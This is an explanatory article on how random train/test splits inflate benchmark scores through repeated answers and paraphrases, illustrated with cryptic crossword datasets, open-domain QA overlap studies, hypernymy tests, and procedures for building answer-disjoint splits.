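# Random and disjoint train/test splits in language-model benchmarks: telling recall from generalisation

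## Random splits and the cryptic crossword clue

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare models. When the models learn from examples, those examples usually have to come from the same collection, so its makers divide it into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, on which they then score it. Usually they assign each item to one of the two sets at random, which is called a random split or, in some papers, a naive split. Other splits keep related items together in the same set, and the same model can score far lower on those. The gap matters because people use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on problems it has not seen.

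### What a held-out score estimates

A model that merely repeated the answers it had already seen would score perfectly on its own training set and be useless on anything else. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, part of the user guide to a widely used machine-learning library, gives this as the reason for holding items back. The quantity of interest is the model's average error over every item it might meet, which statisticians call the risk. Nobody can compute it, since most of those items do not exist yet, so the error rate on a test set stands in for it. Let ℓ(x) be 1 when the model gets item x wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Then:

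risk = E[ℓ(x)], the expected value over all possible items

test error = (ℓ(x₁) + … + ℓ(xₘ)) / m, the average over m test items

When m is large, the test error is close to the risk. For 28,000 independent test items, the standard error is at most 0.3 percentage points, so an unlucky draw matters little. But MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from the French computer science laboratory Loria, requires the test sample to be independent of the training sample. Otherwise, the test error no longer counts as an estimate of the risk.

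Researchers also make choices during training, such as how fast the model should learn and when to stop. If they based those choices on the test score, information about the test items would influence the model. They therefore use a separate part of the data, the development set (or validation set), for these choices and keep the test set for the end. In *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords*, Rozner, Potts and Mahowald (2021) split crossword clues into 60% for training, 20% for development and 20% for test. They fine-tuned T5, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of web text, which means they trained it further on one task. Each example paired a clue with its answer, and training adjusted the model's internal weights to make that answer more probable. They kept the version that did best on the development set and scored it on the test set.

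Nothing in this routine restricts what a model does with its training examples, so it may memorise them. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the custom as "Anything goes on the training set". Only results on the test set can show whether the model learned more than the examples themselves, so the choice of test items matters a great deal.

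### Items that come in families

A random split assumes that items are independent draws from one source. In scikit-learn's wording, a single process generates all the samples and has no memory of earlier ones. The guide adds that this rarely holds in practice, citing a medical dataset with several samples from each patient. Shuffling the samples will put many patients on both sides of the split. A flexible model can then learn the peculiarities of individual patients and do well on the test set, yet fail on a new patient. Its score may be a fair estimate of performance on further samples from the same patients, but the clinic wants to know how the model will perform on new ones.

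Shuffling does little to keep relatives of test items out of the training set. If a test item has one relative in the collection, a 60/20/20 split has a 60% chance of putting that relative in the training set. With two relatives, the chance that at least one ends up there is 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and with four it is 97%. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the training data contains information that lets a model answer test items without the skill the test should measure.

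In the medical case, the solution is to put all of a patient's samples in either the training set or the test set. The patient's identity is the grouping key, the property that decides which items must stay together. Language data seldom has such a label. Two questions can be related through their wording, their answers or the words from which those answers derive, and crossword clues are related in all three ways at once.

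### The anatomy of a cryptic clue

In an American-style crossword a clue is essentially a definition of its answer. The cryptic crossword, the dominant kind in Britain, asks for more. Its clues also contain a definition, nearly always at the beginning or the end, but the rest is wordplay, a set of instructions for building the answer out of letters. No mark shows where one part stops and the other starts. Rozner and colleagues offer this specimen:

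> But everything's really trivial, initially, for a transformer model (4)

The clue reads like a complaint about machine learning. The answer is BERT, a well-known language model. The definition is "a transformer model", since BERT is a type of neural network called a transformer. The wordplay is "But everything's really trivial, initially", where "initially" is the indicator, the word that tells the solver which operation to perform. Here, the solver takes the first letter of each preceding word to get B, E, R, T. The number in brackets is the letter count, or enumeration.

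Definition and wordplay lead to the same four letters, so a solver can be confident of the answer without looking at the grid. In *Cryptonite*, Efrat, Shaham and colleagues (2021) contrast this with the ordinary clue "A Sesame Street character (4)", which could be Elmo or Bert until the solver has a crossing letter. Cryptic clues are convenient for a benchmark because each is a self-contained question with one right answer.

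Clues built from initial letters are one of roughly fifteen major types. "Confused, Bret makes a language model (4)" is an anagram, with "confused" as its indicator. "Language model in somber text (4)" hides the answer across two neighbouring words. "A language model exist? Right time! (4)" has no indicator, and the solver joins BE for "exist", R for "right" and T for "time". "Model Sesame Street character (4)" is two definitions side by side.

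The same operations work for different answers. A clue from *The Guardian*, "Initially, is doctor elated at result of brain operation (4)", yields IDEA by the same first-letter rule, with "result of brain operation" as the definition. Someone who had learned the rule from that clue could solve the BERT clue without having seen BERT in a crossword. The psychologists Friedlander and Fine (2016), in *The Grounded Expertise Components Approach*, describe a cryptic clue as a set of coded instructions that lead to the only correct answer if the solver carries them out precisely. They note that solvers can often work out even a word they do not know. They add that solvers can also intuit the answer from vocabulary and general knowledge, perhaps with the help of crossing letters. Double definitions can be solved only in this second way, since they give the solver no letters to assemble.

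A solver who understands the rules should therefore lose little when an answer is new to the puzzles, provided the word itself is familiar or the wordplay spells it out. A solver who relies on having seen the answer with a similar clue could lose much more. Present-day AI systems do not have this trouble with the puzzles. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a solver that finished all seven puzzles of the October 2026 *Times* championship without an error and faster than any human competitor. The clues are still useful for studying splits because their rules are explicit and their answers recur.

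### Two collections of clues

Most of the evidence on splits in cryptic crosswords comes from two datasets published in 2021. Rozner and colleagues collected theirs from *The Guardian*'s website, and Efrat and colleagues built Cryptonite from two other British newspapers.

| | Guardian set | Cryptonite |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | *The Guardian* | *The Times*, *The Telegraph* |
| Published | July 1999 to October 2020 | October 2000 to October 2020 |
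| Puzzles | 5,518 | 17,375 |
| Clues | 142,380 | 523,114 |
| Different answers | 55,783 | 89,909 |
| Clues per answer | 2.55 | about 5.8 |

Both teams cleaned their data so that each clue could be solved on its own. Rozner and colleagues dropped 15,591 entries from the Guardian puzzles, most of them clues that referred, or might refer, to other clues in the same grid. Efrat and colleagues discarded clues whose answers did not fit the stated letter count, as well as clues with two different answers, which made up under 0.1% of the data.

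Cryptonite has 3.7 times as many clues as the Guardian set but only 1.6 times as many distinct answers. House styles may explain some of the difference, but repetition should also grow with the size of a collection, because setters (the people who compose the puzzles) draw on a limited stock of words. Friedlander and Fine quote a former *Times* crossword editor's advice that setters should choose words familiar to a reasonably educated person. Twenty years of daily puzzles that follow this advice will reuse the same words many times.

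The averages in the table understate how many clues share a typical clue's answer. Suppose one answer has nine clues and another has one. The mean is five clues per answer, but nine of the ten clues share the same answer, so the average clue's answer has 8.2 clues. A random split draws clues rather than answers, so answers with many clues dominate its test set.

### Three ways for items to overlap

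The most obvious overlap is an exact duplicate, where the same clue with the same answer appears in both the training and test sets. Setters, or their newspapers, occasionally reuse clues. Rozner and colleagues removed 1,611 such duplicates, about 1% of the clues left after their other cleaning, and counted two clues as identical if they differed only in capitals, spacing, punctuation or articles. Efrat and colleagues also removed repeated clue–answer pairs.

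Different clues with the same answer survive this treatment, and some are close paraphrases. When Efrat and colleagues split Cryptonite at random, "what we learn by accepting established award" and "what we learn by accepting fixed award" were separated, one in the training set and the other in the test set. The answer to both is ROSETTE (SET inside ROTE), so anyone who remembers the first clue can answer the second without working it out. "Beginning assault" and "start of an attack", both for ONSET, were another such pair. Other clues with the same answer share little wording, like the BERT clues that use an anagram and a double definition. *Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?* (2024) observes that clues with the same answer also tend to resemble each other in the Guardian set, even though every clue–answer pair in it is unique.

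Answers can also be different forms of one word. ABDICATE and ABDICATES share a lemma, or dictionary form, and a clue for one can easily resemble a clue for the other with a verb ending changed. A program that compares answers letter by letter will still treat them as unrelated. Spelling variants raise the same problem. Deleting exact duplicates removes neither kind of overlap, and even a rule that keeps identical answers in the same set can put ABDICATE in the training set and ABDICATES in the test set.

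This also happens outside crosswords. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three popular sets of factual questions with random splits and no exact duplicate questions. Between 58% and 72% of the test questions had an answer that also occurred in training. Annotators then compared 1,000 test questions from each set with training questions that had similar answers, and found a paraphrase with the same answer for 28% to 34% of the test questions. One set had "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" in the test data and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" in the training data. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

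Filters at the largest AI developers have the same limit. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of programming problems, which are items worded differently where learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The two ROSETTE clues would be semantic duplicates by this definition, but the anagram and the double definition for BERT would not, even though they share an answer. When the researchers applied published filtering methods to the pairs they had confirmed, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together caught 10.9% on the CodeForces benchmark and 0.6% on MBPP.

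### Memorisation and generalisation

To say how much a model owes to such overlap, one needs a comparison between training with the related item and training without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, give the idea an exact form for a single training text x:

memorisation of x = average score on x when training includes x − average score on x when training leaves x out

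They estimated both averages by training 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the texts, and comparing the models that had seen x with those that had not. On a benchmark with exact duplicates removed, the test item is never in the training set, so the comparison has to be between models trained with and without similar items. Generalisation is then how well a model does on an item when its training set contained nothing similar, and memorisation is how much a similar item in the training set improves that performance.

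Having "nothing similar" in the training set is a strict condition. Zhang and colleagues found that texts with many near-duplicates score low on their measure, because a model that misses one copy still learns from the rest. The same applies to a clue with a common answer. Removing one related clue from the training set changes little, and the difference becomes visible only when all of them are removed. Which clues count as related depends on the grouping key, which may be the answer, the lemma or something broader.

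This definition of memorisation is also broad. A model that has seen "established" stand for SET in one ROSETTE clue may have stored the answer, or it may have learned a synonym that will help with many other answers. Both would count as memorisation, because the difference between the two averages measures how much the model depended on the similar item, not what it learned from it.

A model that memorises more does not necessarily generalise less. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) argue that many tasks need both, whereas an older view held that generalisation begins where memorisation ends. For example, an English speaker can derive "jumped" from "jump" by rule but has to remember that "go" becomes "went". They study a simplified learning problem in which a rule produces most of the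 training labels and the rest are random, so the model can only memorise those. Models with enough spare capacity can learn the rule and remember the exceptions.

Cryptic crosswords also require both rules and memorised facts. Taking first letters is a rule, while the convention that "right" may stand for R has to be memorised. A fine-tuned model may use both on a single clue, recalling a likely answer from the definition and then checking it against the letters. Accuracy on a random split combines three abilities that Lewis and colleagues separate in question answering: recalling the answer to a question seen in training, matching a new question to an answer seen in training, and answering a new question with a new answer.

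## How a repeated answer raises a test score

Suppose the training set contains the ROSETTE clue with "established award", and the test set contains its twin with "fixed award". Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that the words of the training clue make ROSETTE a more probable output. The same weights process every clue, so the change also affects other clues, especially those with similar wording. The test clue has the same letter count as the training clue and shares six of its seven words. The model therefore gives ROSETTE a high probability for the test clue too, and its answer is marked correct without it having to work out any of the wordplay.

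A stored answer can also help when two clues have little in common. The anagram and the double definition for BERT share only the word "model" and the letter count, but a model trained on the anagram has learned that BERT is a possible crossword answer. To solve the double definition, it only has to rank BERT above the other four-letter answers in its training data. Lewis and colleagues call this answer classification, because a program that picks from a fixed list of training answers could do it. Picking well may take knowledge, such as who lives on Sesame Street, but the model never has to produce an answer that isn't on the list.

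### How often the answer is in the training set

Both routes need at least one training clue with the right answer. The earlier calculation for related items applies here too. If k clues in the whole collection share an answer and one of them is in the test set, then under a 60/20/20 split:

probability that the answer occurs in training = 1 − 0.4^(k−1)

When a random 60% of the clues go into training, a test clue whose answer has two clues in the dataset (k = 2) has a 60% chance of sharing that answer with a training clue. The chance rises to 97% for k = 5. If 90% of the clues go into training, the chance is already 90% for k = 2.

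The Guardian set has 2.55 clues per answer on average. This limits the share of test clues with a familiar answer to a fairly narrow range, though the exact share depends on how many clues each answer has. For an answer with k clues, the average number that would have no matching answer in the training set, if they were placed in the test set, is k × 0.4^(k−1). This is 1 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 2, 0.48 for k = 3 and less after that. Since it never exceeds 1, the 55,783 answers can have at most 55,783 such clues in total, or 39% of all 142,380. The lowest total that fits the same average is 23%, which comes from a mixture of answers with one clue and answers with three. Between 61% and 77% of the test clues therefore have an answer that also occurs in training.

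For Cryptonite, the same argument gives at least 83%. A larger version of T5 scored 56.2% on Cryptonite's random split, but only 7.6% when the training and test sets shared no answers.

### What word matching achieves

Rozner and colleagues tested how well clues can be answered from similar wording alone, using a nearest-neighbour program with no knowledge of language. The program counts how often each word appears in a clue, ignoring word order, and treats the letter count in brackets as one more word. For a test clue, it finds the training clues with the most similar counts and returns their answers, leaving out those of the wrong length. It cannot recognise synonyms, so it treats "fixed" as being as far from "established" as from "banana". The experiment took about ten minutes on a 2013 laptop.

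The program solved 6.1% of the test clues on the random split, and for 11.3% the right answer was among its first ten candidates. A solver by Robin Deits, with hand-written rules for anagrams, initial letters, hidden words, insertions and reversals, solved 7.3% and needed roughly 300 hours of processor time. A program with none of the rules of cryptic crosswords therefore did nearly as well as one built around them. It also relied on matching to produce answers of the right length. When the clues included the letter count, 85% of its raw candidates had the right length, compared with 13% without it, because the token "(7)" made it more likely to match other clues with seven-letter answers.

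The program can only return answers from the training set, so it must score zero when the training and test sets share no answers. Rozner and colleagues measured 0.0% on a stricter split, which puts all answers with the same first two letters in the same set.

T5 scored 16.3% on the same random split, but 2.8% on the test clues whose answer did not occur in training. The other clues, which had a familiar answer, made up 61% to 77% of the test set. T5 must have solved about (16.3 − 0.39 × 2.8) / 0.61 = 25% of them if their share was 61%, and about 20% if it was 77%. In either case, they accounted for at least 93% of its correct answers. Word matching solved only 8% to 10% of them, so most clues with the same answer share too few words for a crude comparison to work. T5 solved about two and a half times as many, which suggests that it also connected clues through synonyms or chose well among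 familiar answers.

Some of this advantage probably comes from T5's pretraining rather than from the training clues. Answers that recur in crosswords tend to be common words, which appeared more often in the web text on which Google trained T5. A clue for a rare word would therefore have been harder for T5 under any split.

### Repeated questions and repeated answers

The crossword figures lump near-identical clues together with clues that merely share an answer. Lewis and colleagues separated the two in their study of factual questions. Their three datasets differ in source and size as well as in overlap:

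| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | search engine | trivia websites | search engine |
| Training questions | 79,168 | 78,785 | 3,778 |
| Test questions | 3,610 | 11,313 | 2,032 |
| Answer also in training | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Paraphrase also in training | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

A program found the shared answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It counted an overlap if any accepted answer to a test question was also accepted for a training question. TriviaQA accepts an average of 13.7 versions of each answer, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions. The extra versions create more chances for a match, which helps explain TriviaQA's higher rate of overlap.

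The researchers had people identify paraphrases because a program would have missed some pairs and wrongly accepted others. For each test question in their sample, they listed training questions whose answer matched, contained or was part of the test answer. If there were more than 50, they kept the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. Three annotators then searched the lists for paraphrases. Two people checked 100 of the questions and agreed 93% of the time. Since the annotators saw only the listed candidates, the true share of repeated questions may be somewhat higher. In Natural Questions, a repeated question had an average of 2.8 versions in the training set.

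About a fifth of the pairs took some effort to recognise. One TriviaQA question asks for the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived. Its counterpart asks where Aidan founded a monastery in 653 and mentions that a 1970s folk-rock band shared the island's name. Linking these two questions requires a good deal of understanding, even if the system then returns a stored answer.

Repetition can also reward a system for learning a dataset's oddities. The WebQuestions training set includes "where is isthmus of panama located?", and the test set includes the same question with "on the map" added. Costa Rica is an accepted answer to both. Few people would give that answer, but a system that memorised it from the training set would be marked correct.

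The annotations divide each test set into three groups, or strata: questions with a paraphrase in training, questions that share only their answer with a training question, and questions whose answer does not occur in training. In Natural Questions, these make up 32.5%, 31.1% and 36.4% of the test set. Lewis and colleagues then scored a range of systems on each group, counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. Four of them show the range:

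| System, on Natural Questions | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART and the much larger T5-11B are language models that answer from their weights alone, after fine-tuning on the training questions. Fusion-in-Decoder first retrieves 100 passages from Wikipedia and then writes an answer based on them. The nearest-neighbour system is a more capable version of the crossword program. It uses a neural network to represent the meaning of each question as numbers, finds the training question with the closest meaning, and copies its answer.

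On repeated questions, the four systems are within ten points of each other, and the copying system scores slightly higher than BART. On questions with no overlap, Fusion-in-Decoder gets about a third right, while BART gets almost none. On new questions whose answers appear in the training data, BART scores 10.2%, close to the 7.0% that the copying system gets by finding a different question with the same answer. These scores give little evidence that BART can do more than remember training questions well and choose, to a limited extent, among their answers.

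T5-11B's larger size helped in every group. The model had the best score on repeated questions, which Lewis and colleagues attribute to a greater capacity to store and recognise them. It also trained on the development questions, which gave it about 10% more data than the other systems had. The overlap counts leave those questions out, so a few of the questions counted as new may have been familiar to it.

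### Dividing up a single score

The overall score is the average of the scores for the three groups, weighted by their size. For BART this gives:

0.325 × 67.6 + 0.311 × 10.2 + 0.364 × 0.8 = 22.0 + 3.2 + 0.3 ≈ 25.4

Repeated questions contribute 22.0 of the 25.4 points, or about 86%, although they make up less than a third of the test set. For Fusion-in-Decoder:

0.325 × 71.3 + 0.311 × 48.3 + 0.364 × 34.5 = 23.2 + 15.0 + 12.6 ≈ 50.8

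Here their share is about 46%. The two systems earn almost the same number of points from repeated questions, so nearly all of the difference between their scores comes from the other groups.

Both sums fall slightly short of the reported totals, 26.5 and 51.4. Those totals cover all 3,610 test questions, whereas the share of repeated questions is an estimate from the 1,000 that annotators checked. An estimate from a sample of that size can easily be off by a percentage point or two. If repeated questions made up 34.5% of the test set and the middle group 29.1%, the sum for BART would match its reported score. The sums for the other systems in the table are also low. Every sum uses the same sample, so this is what one would expect if the sample contained too few repeated questions.

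The weighted sum also shows that a single score can understate the difference between two systems. On the full test set, Fusion-in-Decoder scores about twice as high as BART. On the 67.5% of questions that are not repeated, it averages 41% and BART averages 5%, about eight times as high. Repeated questions narrow the gap because both systems can answer them. The larger gap is more informative for a user who will ask new questions.

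The 86% is the share of BART's correct answers that came from questions with paraphrases in the training data. BART would presumably still have got a few of these right after training without the paraphrases, so the 86% should not be read as the share of its score due to memory.

The groups also differ in difficulty. Lewis and colleagues point out that frequent answers, such as countries, whole numbers and public figures, should be rarer among the questions with no overlap. A system that is worse at rare answers would therefore score lower on those questions even if it had stored nothing. The effect can be large. *Our Own Jev* (2026), a paper on training language models to make decisions about recorded sessions, found that 56 of its 200 held-out sessions overlapped with the training data. On one of the paper's measures, a model with no training on the sessions scored 83.9% on those 56 and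 68.1% on the other 144, a gap of almost 16 points that recall from the training set cannot explain.

This objection is weaker for BART than for most models. BART scores 67 points higher on repeated questions than on questions with no overlap, while Fusion-in-Decoder scores 37 points higher on the same questions. Even if difficulty explained all of Fusion-in-Decoder's gap, BART's would still be 30 points larger.

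### Overlap in datasets now in use

Researchers still use Natural Questions without removing the overlap between its training and test sets. For instance, *CO-GRAFT* (2026) trains search agents (language models that look things up before answering) on the training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tests them on questions from the same two datasets. *Search-R1* (2025) established this method and also tests on five other datasets.

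*Dr. Free* (2026) checked that training set against 51,713 test questions from seven benchmarks. It counted a match when a training question shared an accepted answer with a test question and at least 60% of the distinct words across the two questions appeared in both. Only 1,108 test questions, or 2.1%, had a match, and 14 had an exact copy. A low overall rate is expected, because most of the test questions come from datasets that Search-R1 did not train on. But if 32.5% of Natural Questions' 3,610 test questions are repeats, as the annotators found, that benchmark alone should contain about 1,170 repeats, more than the check found in all seven.

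The rule's threshold explains much of the difference. Natural Questions has "who has scored more goals in the premier league" in its test set and "most goals scored by a premier league player" in its training set. The annotators counted these as the same question. Leaving out articles, the two share four of their eleven distinct words, or 36%, so the rule would miss the pair.

*FlexiSLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the overlap between training and test prompts, and measures its effect on scores. FlexiSLM is a language model that listens and replies in speech. Its developers compared its training prompts with those of eight evaluation sets and found exact matches for 36% of the prompts in SD-QA, a set of spoken factual questions, and for 20% of those in another set, Llama Questions. The repeated prompts were mostly short requests for common facts, such as the capital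 of New Zealand. The developers note that different collections can easily include the same questions of this kind independently.

They then removed the exact matches and scored the models again. FlexiSLM's score on SD-QA fell from 60 to 50, while the scores of six models from other developers fell by only 2 to 6 points. The smaller drop suggests that the removed questions were easier than average. The other 4 to 8 points of FlexiSLM's drop are a rough estimate of what it gained by training on those questions. The estimate could be too low, because the other models may have trained on some of them too. FlexiSLM's average score over all eight sets fell only from 67.2 to 65.9, and the models kept their order.

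Even the corrected scores probably include some recall. FlexiSLM was also trained on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and exact matching flagged 0.7% and 1.5% of the test prompts from those sets. Matching short runs of text flagged about 7% of each. Lewis and colleagues' annotators had found paraphrases for 33.6% and 27.5% of the test questions. Li and colleagues removed only the exact matches, so most reworded questions would have stayed in.

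Overlap can also occur without visibly raising the score. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) compared DeepScaleR, a widely used set of mathematics training problems, with the 500 test problems of MATH-500. Several automatic checks flagged possible matches, and a review of these found that 67 test problems (13.4%) had a near-duplicate in the training set or a version with different numbers. After training with the paper's method, the model solved 66.6% of the overlapping problems and 64.8% of the others, a difference far too small to be meaningful with so few problems.

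The training method is a likely reason. The model saw only the questions from DeepScaleR, wrote its own solutions and trained on those, whether or not they were correct. A training problem that matched a test problem therefore came without a correct answer to memorise. Where only the numbers differed, the training problem's answer would usually have been wrong for the test problem anyway. By contrast, a crossword clue for ROSETTE has the same answer in the test set as in training, and fine-tuning gives the model that answer.

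## Splits in which no answer is shared

Fine-tuning cannot give a model the answer to a test clue if every clue with that answer is in the test set. An answer-disjoint split therefore assigns each answer to the training, development or test set and puts all of that answer's clues in the same set. Efrat and colleagues call this the answer split, and Rozner and colleagues call it the disjoint split. Several years earlier, researchers studying relations between words had met a form of the same problem that is harder to fix.

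### Building the split

The procedure reduces each answer to a standard spelling, groups the clues by that spelling, and puts whole groups into sets until each set is large enough. A final check confirms that no answer occurs in two sets. For N clues and a 60/20/20 split, it looks like this:

```
function key(answer):
    return answer in lower case, without spaces or punctuation

groups = {}
for each (clue, answer) in the collection:
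    add (clue, answer) to groups[key(answer)]

for each group in groups, in random order:
    if size(test) < 0.2 × N:      add the whole group to test
    else if size(dev) < 0.2 × N:  add the whole group to dev
    else:                         add the whole group to train

check that no key occurs in more than one of train, dev and test
```

Here are ten invented clues to try it on:

| Clue | Answer as recorded | Key |
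|---|---|---|
| Melon crushed for another fruit (5) | LEMON | lemon |
| Fruit found in golem only (5) | LEMON | lemon |
| The French Monday, briefly, is a dud (5) | LEMON | lemon |
| Diamonds with the best dessert (3,5) | ICE CREAM | icecream |
| I yell, we hear, for a frozen treat (3-5) | ICE-CREAM | icecream |
| Organ inside bear (3) | EAR | ear |
| Listener's piece of corn (3) | EAR | ear |
| Canoe wrecked in deep water (5) | OCEAN | ocean |
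| Pots turned over at a halt (4) | STOP | stop |
| Strange thing, darkness (5) | NIGHT | night |

The targets are six clues for training and two each for development and test. Suppose the random order is EAR, NIGHT, LEMON, OCEAN, ICE CREAM, STOP. The two EAR clues fill the test set. NIGHT goes into the development set, which still has room for one clue, so all three LEMON clues go there too. The remaining four clues go into training. No answer occurs in two sets, but training has four clues instead of six, and development has four instead of two. Swapping the LEMON clues with the STOP clue restores the target sizes.

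*SpanSeq* (Ferrer Florensa, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues, 2024), a tool for splitting collections of genes and proteins, automates such exchanges. It places the largest groups first, then swaps groups between sets for as long as this evens out the sizes. In a large collection of clues, a single group barely affects the size of a set. Cryptonite's answer-disjoint split has 470,803 training clues, 26,156 development clues and 26,157 test clues. The three sets contain 80,837, 4,534 and 4,538 different answers. These add up to 89,909, the number of different answers in the whole collection, so no answer appears in more than one set. Each set also has about 5.8 clues per answer, so rare answers are no more common in the test set than in the training set.

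Without a standard spelling, ICE CREAM and ICE-CREAM would count as different answers and could end up on opposite sides of the split. The problem is not rare, since about one in six answers in the Guardian set has more than one word. Rozner and colleagues ignore capitals and spaces when they mark a model's output, and the key should ignore at least as much. A key can also ignore too much, as the one above does when it merges NOWHERE with NOW HERE. That mistake is nearly harmless because it only puts two unrelated groups on the same side, whereas a missed match leaks an answer.

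Another option is to keep one clue for each answer and discard the rest. A random split then can't put the same answer in both the training and test sets. Ferrer Florensa and colleagues say this is common practice with biological sequences, but warn that it may leave too little data for training. It would remove 61% of the clues in the Guardian set and 83% of those in Cryptonite, whereas assigning all clues with the same answer to the same set discards none.

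### Items with two keys

In a hypernymy test, a model sees two words and decides whether one is a kind of the other, such as whether a cat is a kind of animal. Grouping items by answer would be useless because the answer is always yes or no. The words themselves can reveal the answer, and each item has two words.

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, named the problem "lexical memorization". A classifier trained on many correct pairs ending in "animal" may learn to accept any pair ending in "animal", even "banana, animal". To measure this, they trained classifiers that received only the identity of the second word and compared them with classifiers that also received information about the contexts in which words occur. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the true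 pairs and raises few false alarms. On a random split of BLESS, a dataset of 14,547 pairs, both versions scored 0.960, even though a classifier that never sees the first word cannot determine whether the two words are related. On a smaller dataset, the context information raised the score from 0.638 to 0.802.

A year earlier, Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014), in *Inclusive yet Selective*, had removed shared words from the same dataset. BLESS covers 200 concepts, such as "van" and "horse", each paired with many other words. They held out one concept at a time, trained on the other 199, and left out every training pair whose second word also occurred in the test pairs. They trained two classifiers to choose among four relations between the words in a pair. Concat received numerical descriptions of the two words side by side, and Diff received the differences between those descriptions. When test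 words could also occur in training, Concat reached 98% accuracy and Diff 90%. When they could not, Concat fell to 76% and Diff to 84%, which made Diff the more accurate of the two.

When each example pairs two items, keeping only one of them from appearing in both the training and test sets may leave most of the leakage in place. Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026), in *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, studied models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a small molecule. Their dataset has 12,010 enzymes but only 1,354 molecules, so the same molecule appears with many enzymes. They measured how often a model ranks a true pair above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The model FusionESP scored 0.968 when the training and test sets shared no enzyme, but 0.724 when they shared no molecule.

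To keep both members of a test pair unseen, one can drop the training items that overlap with the test set. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, do this with a dataset that pairs individuals with categories. If (George Washington, President of the United States) is in the test set, they remove every pair containing either George Washington or President of the United States from the training and development data. This removes the pair (George Washington, general), which may have been a useful example of what a general is.

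The amount of training data this filter removes depends on the size of the test set. Gupta and colleagues divided their data into 83 small test sets, used one at a time, and so kept 90% of the original training data on average. With fewer and larger test sets, they would have lost more. Their approach took more computing time, since each test set needs its own training run. In the easiest version of the task, the model had to tell (Mumbai, city) from (city, Mumbai), and the filter lowered F1 from 0.98 to 0.96. In a harder version, the model had to reject wrong categories of the right general sort, such as (George Washington, astronomer), and F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.69. Having 10% less training data may explain part of this fall, but the easy version lost the same share of data and its F1 fell by only 0.02.

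Levy and colleagues avoided repeated training by dividing the vocabulary instead. Each word goes to the training side or the test side at random, and a pair stays in the dataset only if both of its words are on the same side. This cost them about half of each dataset. The loss follows from a short calculation. If set i receives a share pᵢ of the words, and pairs combine words at random, then:

share of pairs that survive = p₁² + p₂² + … 

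Splitting the words into two equal halves keeps 0.25 + 0.25 = 50% of the pairs. Adding a third set keeps fewer. For the surviving pairs to be divided 70/25/5 between training, test and development, the words must be divided in proportion to the square roots of these numbers (54%, 32% and 14%), and only 41% of the pairs survive. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, aimed for roughly this division and kept 28,295 of 70,679 pairs, or 40%.

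They also explain why the development set needs its own words. In their experience, tuning the model's settings on a development set that shared words with the training set rewarded memorisation and produced a model that did worse on the test set.

Choosing carefully how to divide the vocabulary can reduce the number of pairs lost. *RankAlign* (2025), a paper on inconsistencies in language models' judgements, treats each word as a point and each pair as a link between two points. It then uses an algorithm to look for a division of the points that cuts few links, since pairs whose links are cut must be discarded. From about 4,000 pairs, this left 2,676 for training and 419 for testing, a loss of about 23%. Dividing the vocabulary at random in the same proportions would have lost about 41%. Requiring only the category words to be disjoint lost no pairs. The dataset has 44 category words, and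 reserving ten for the test set gave 3,013 training pairs and 1,005 test pairs.

Instead of dropping pairs, one can extend the grouping rule so that two pairs belong together if they share a word or are connected by a chain of pairs that do. These groups are called connected components, and assigning each one to a single set loses no data. However, long chains would probably put nearly all the pairs in one component, which could not be divided between sets. George Washington is linked to "general", "general" is linked to every other general, and one general who was also an explorer links them to all the explorers. The dataset of Gupta and colleagues also contains deliberately wrong pairs, such as (George Washington, river), which add more links.

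*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026), a tool for splitting biochemical data, combines the two approaches. When a component is too large, the program divides it into communities, which are clusters with many internal links and few external ones, and assigns each community to a set. It then removes the training items that are still linked to a test item. Few items need to be removed, because few links cross between communities.

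Some researchers doubt that both words in a test pair should always be new. *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset that grades how far one word is a kind of another, repeats an argument by Shwartz and colleagues that a random split is closer to ordinary use, because a system will often have to judge a new pair of words it has already seen separately. It can then legitimately use what it has learned about each word, such as that "animal" is usually a category.

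### The Cryptonite experiment

Crossword clues can be split on a single key, so Efrat and colleagues could compare the two kinds of split without losing data. They fine-tuned T5-Large, which has 770 million weights, on about 470,000 clues and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. They also ran a newer version of Deits's rule-based solver.

| | Random split | Answer-disjoint split |
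|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 56.16% | 7.64% |
| Rule-based solver | 8.43% | 8.58% |

T5's score dropped by 48.5 percentage points, while the solver, which uses hand-written rules and learns nothing from the training clues, scored about the same on both test sets. T5 looks more than six times as good as the solver on the random split but is slightly worse on the split with no shared answers.

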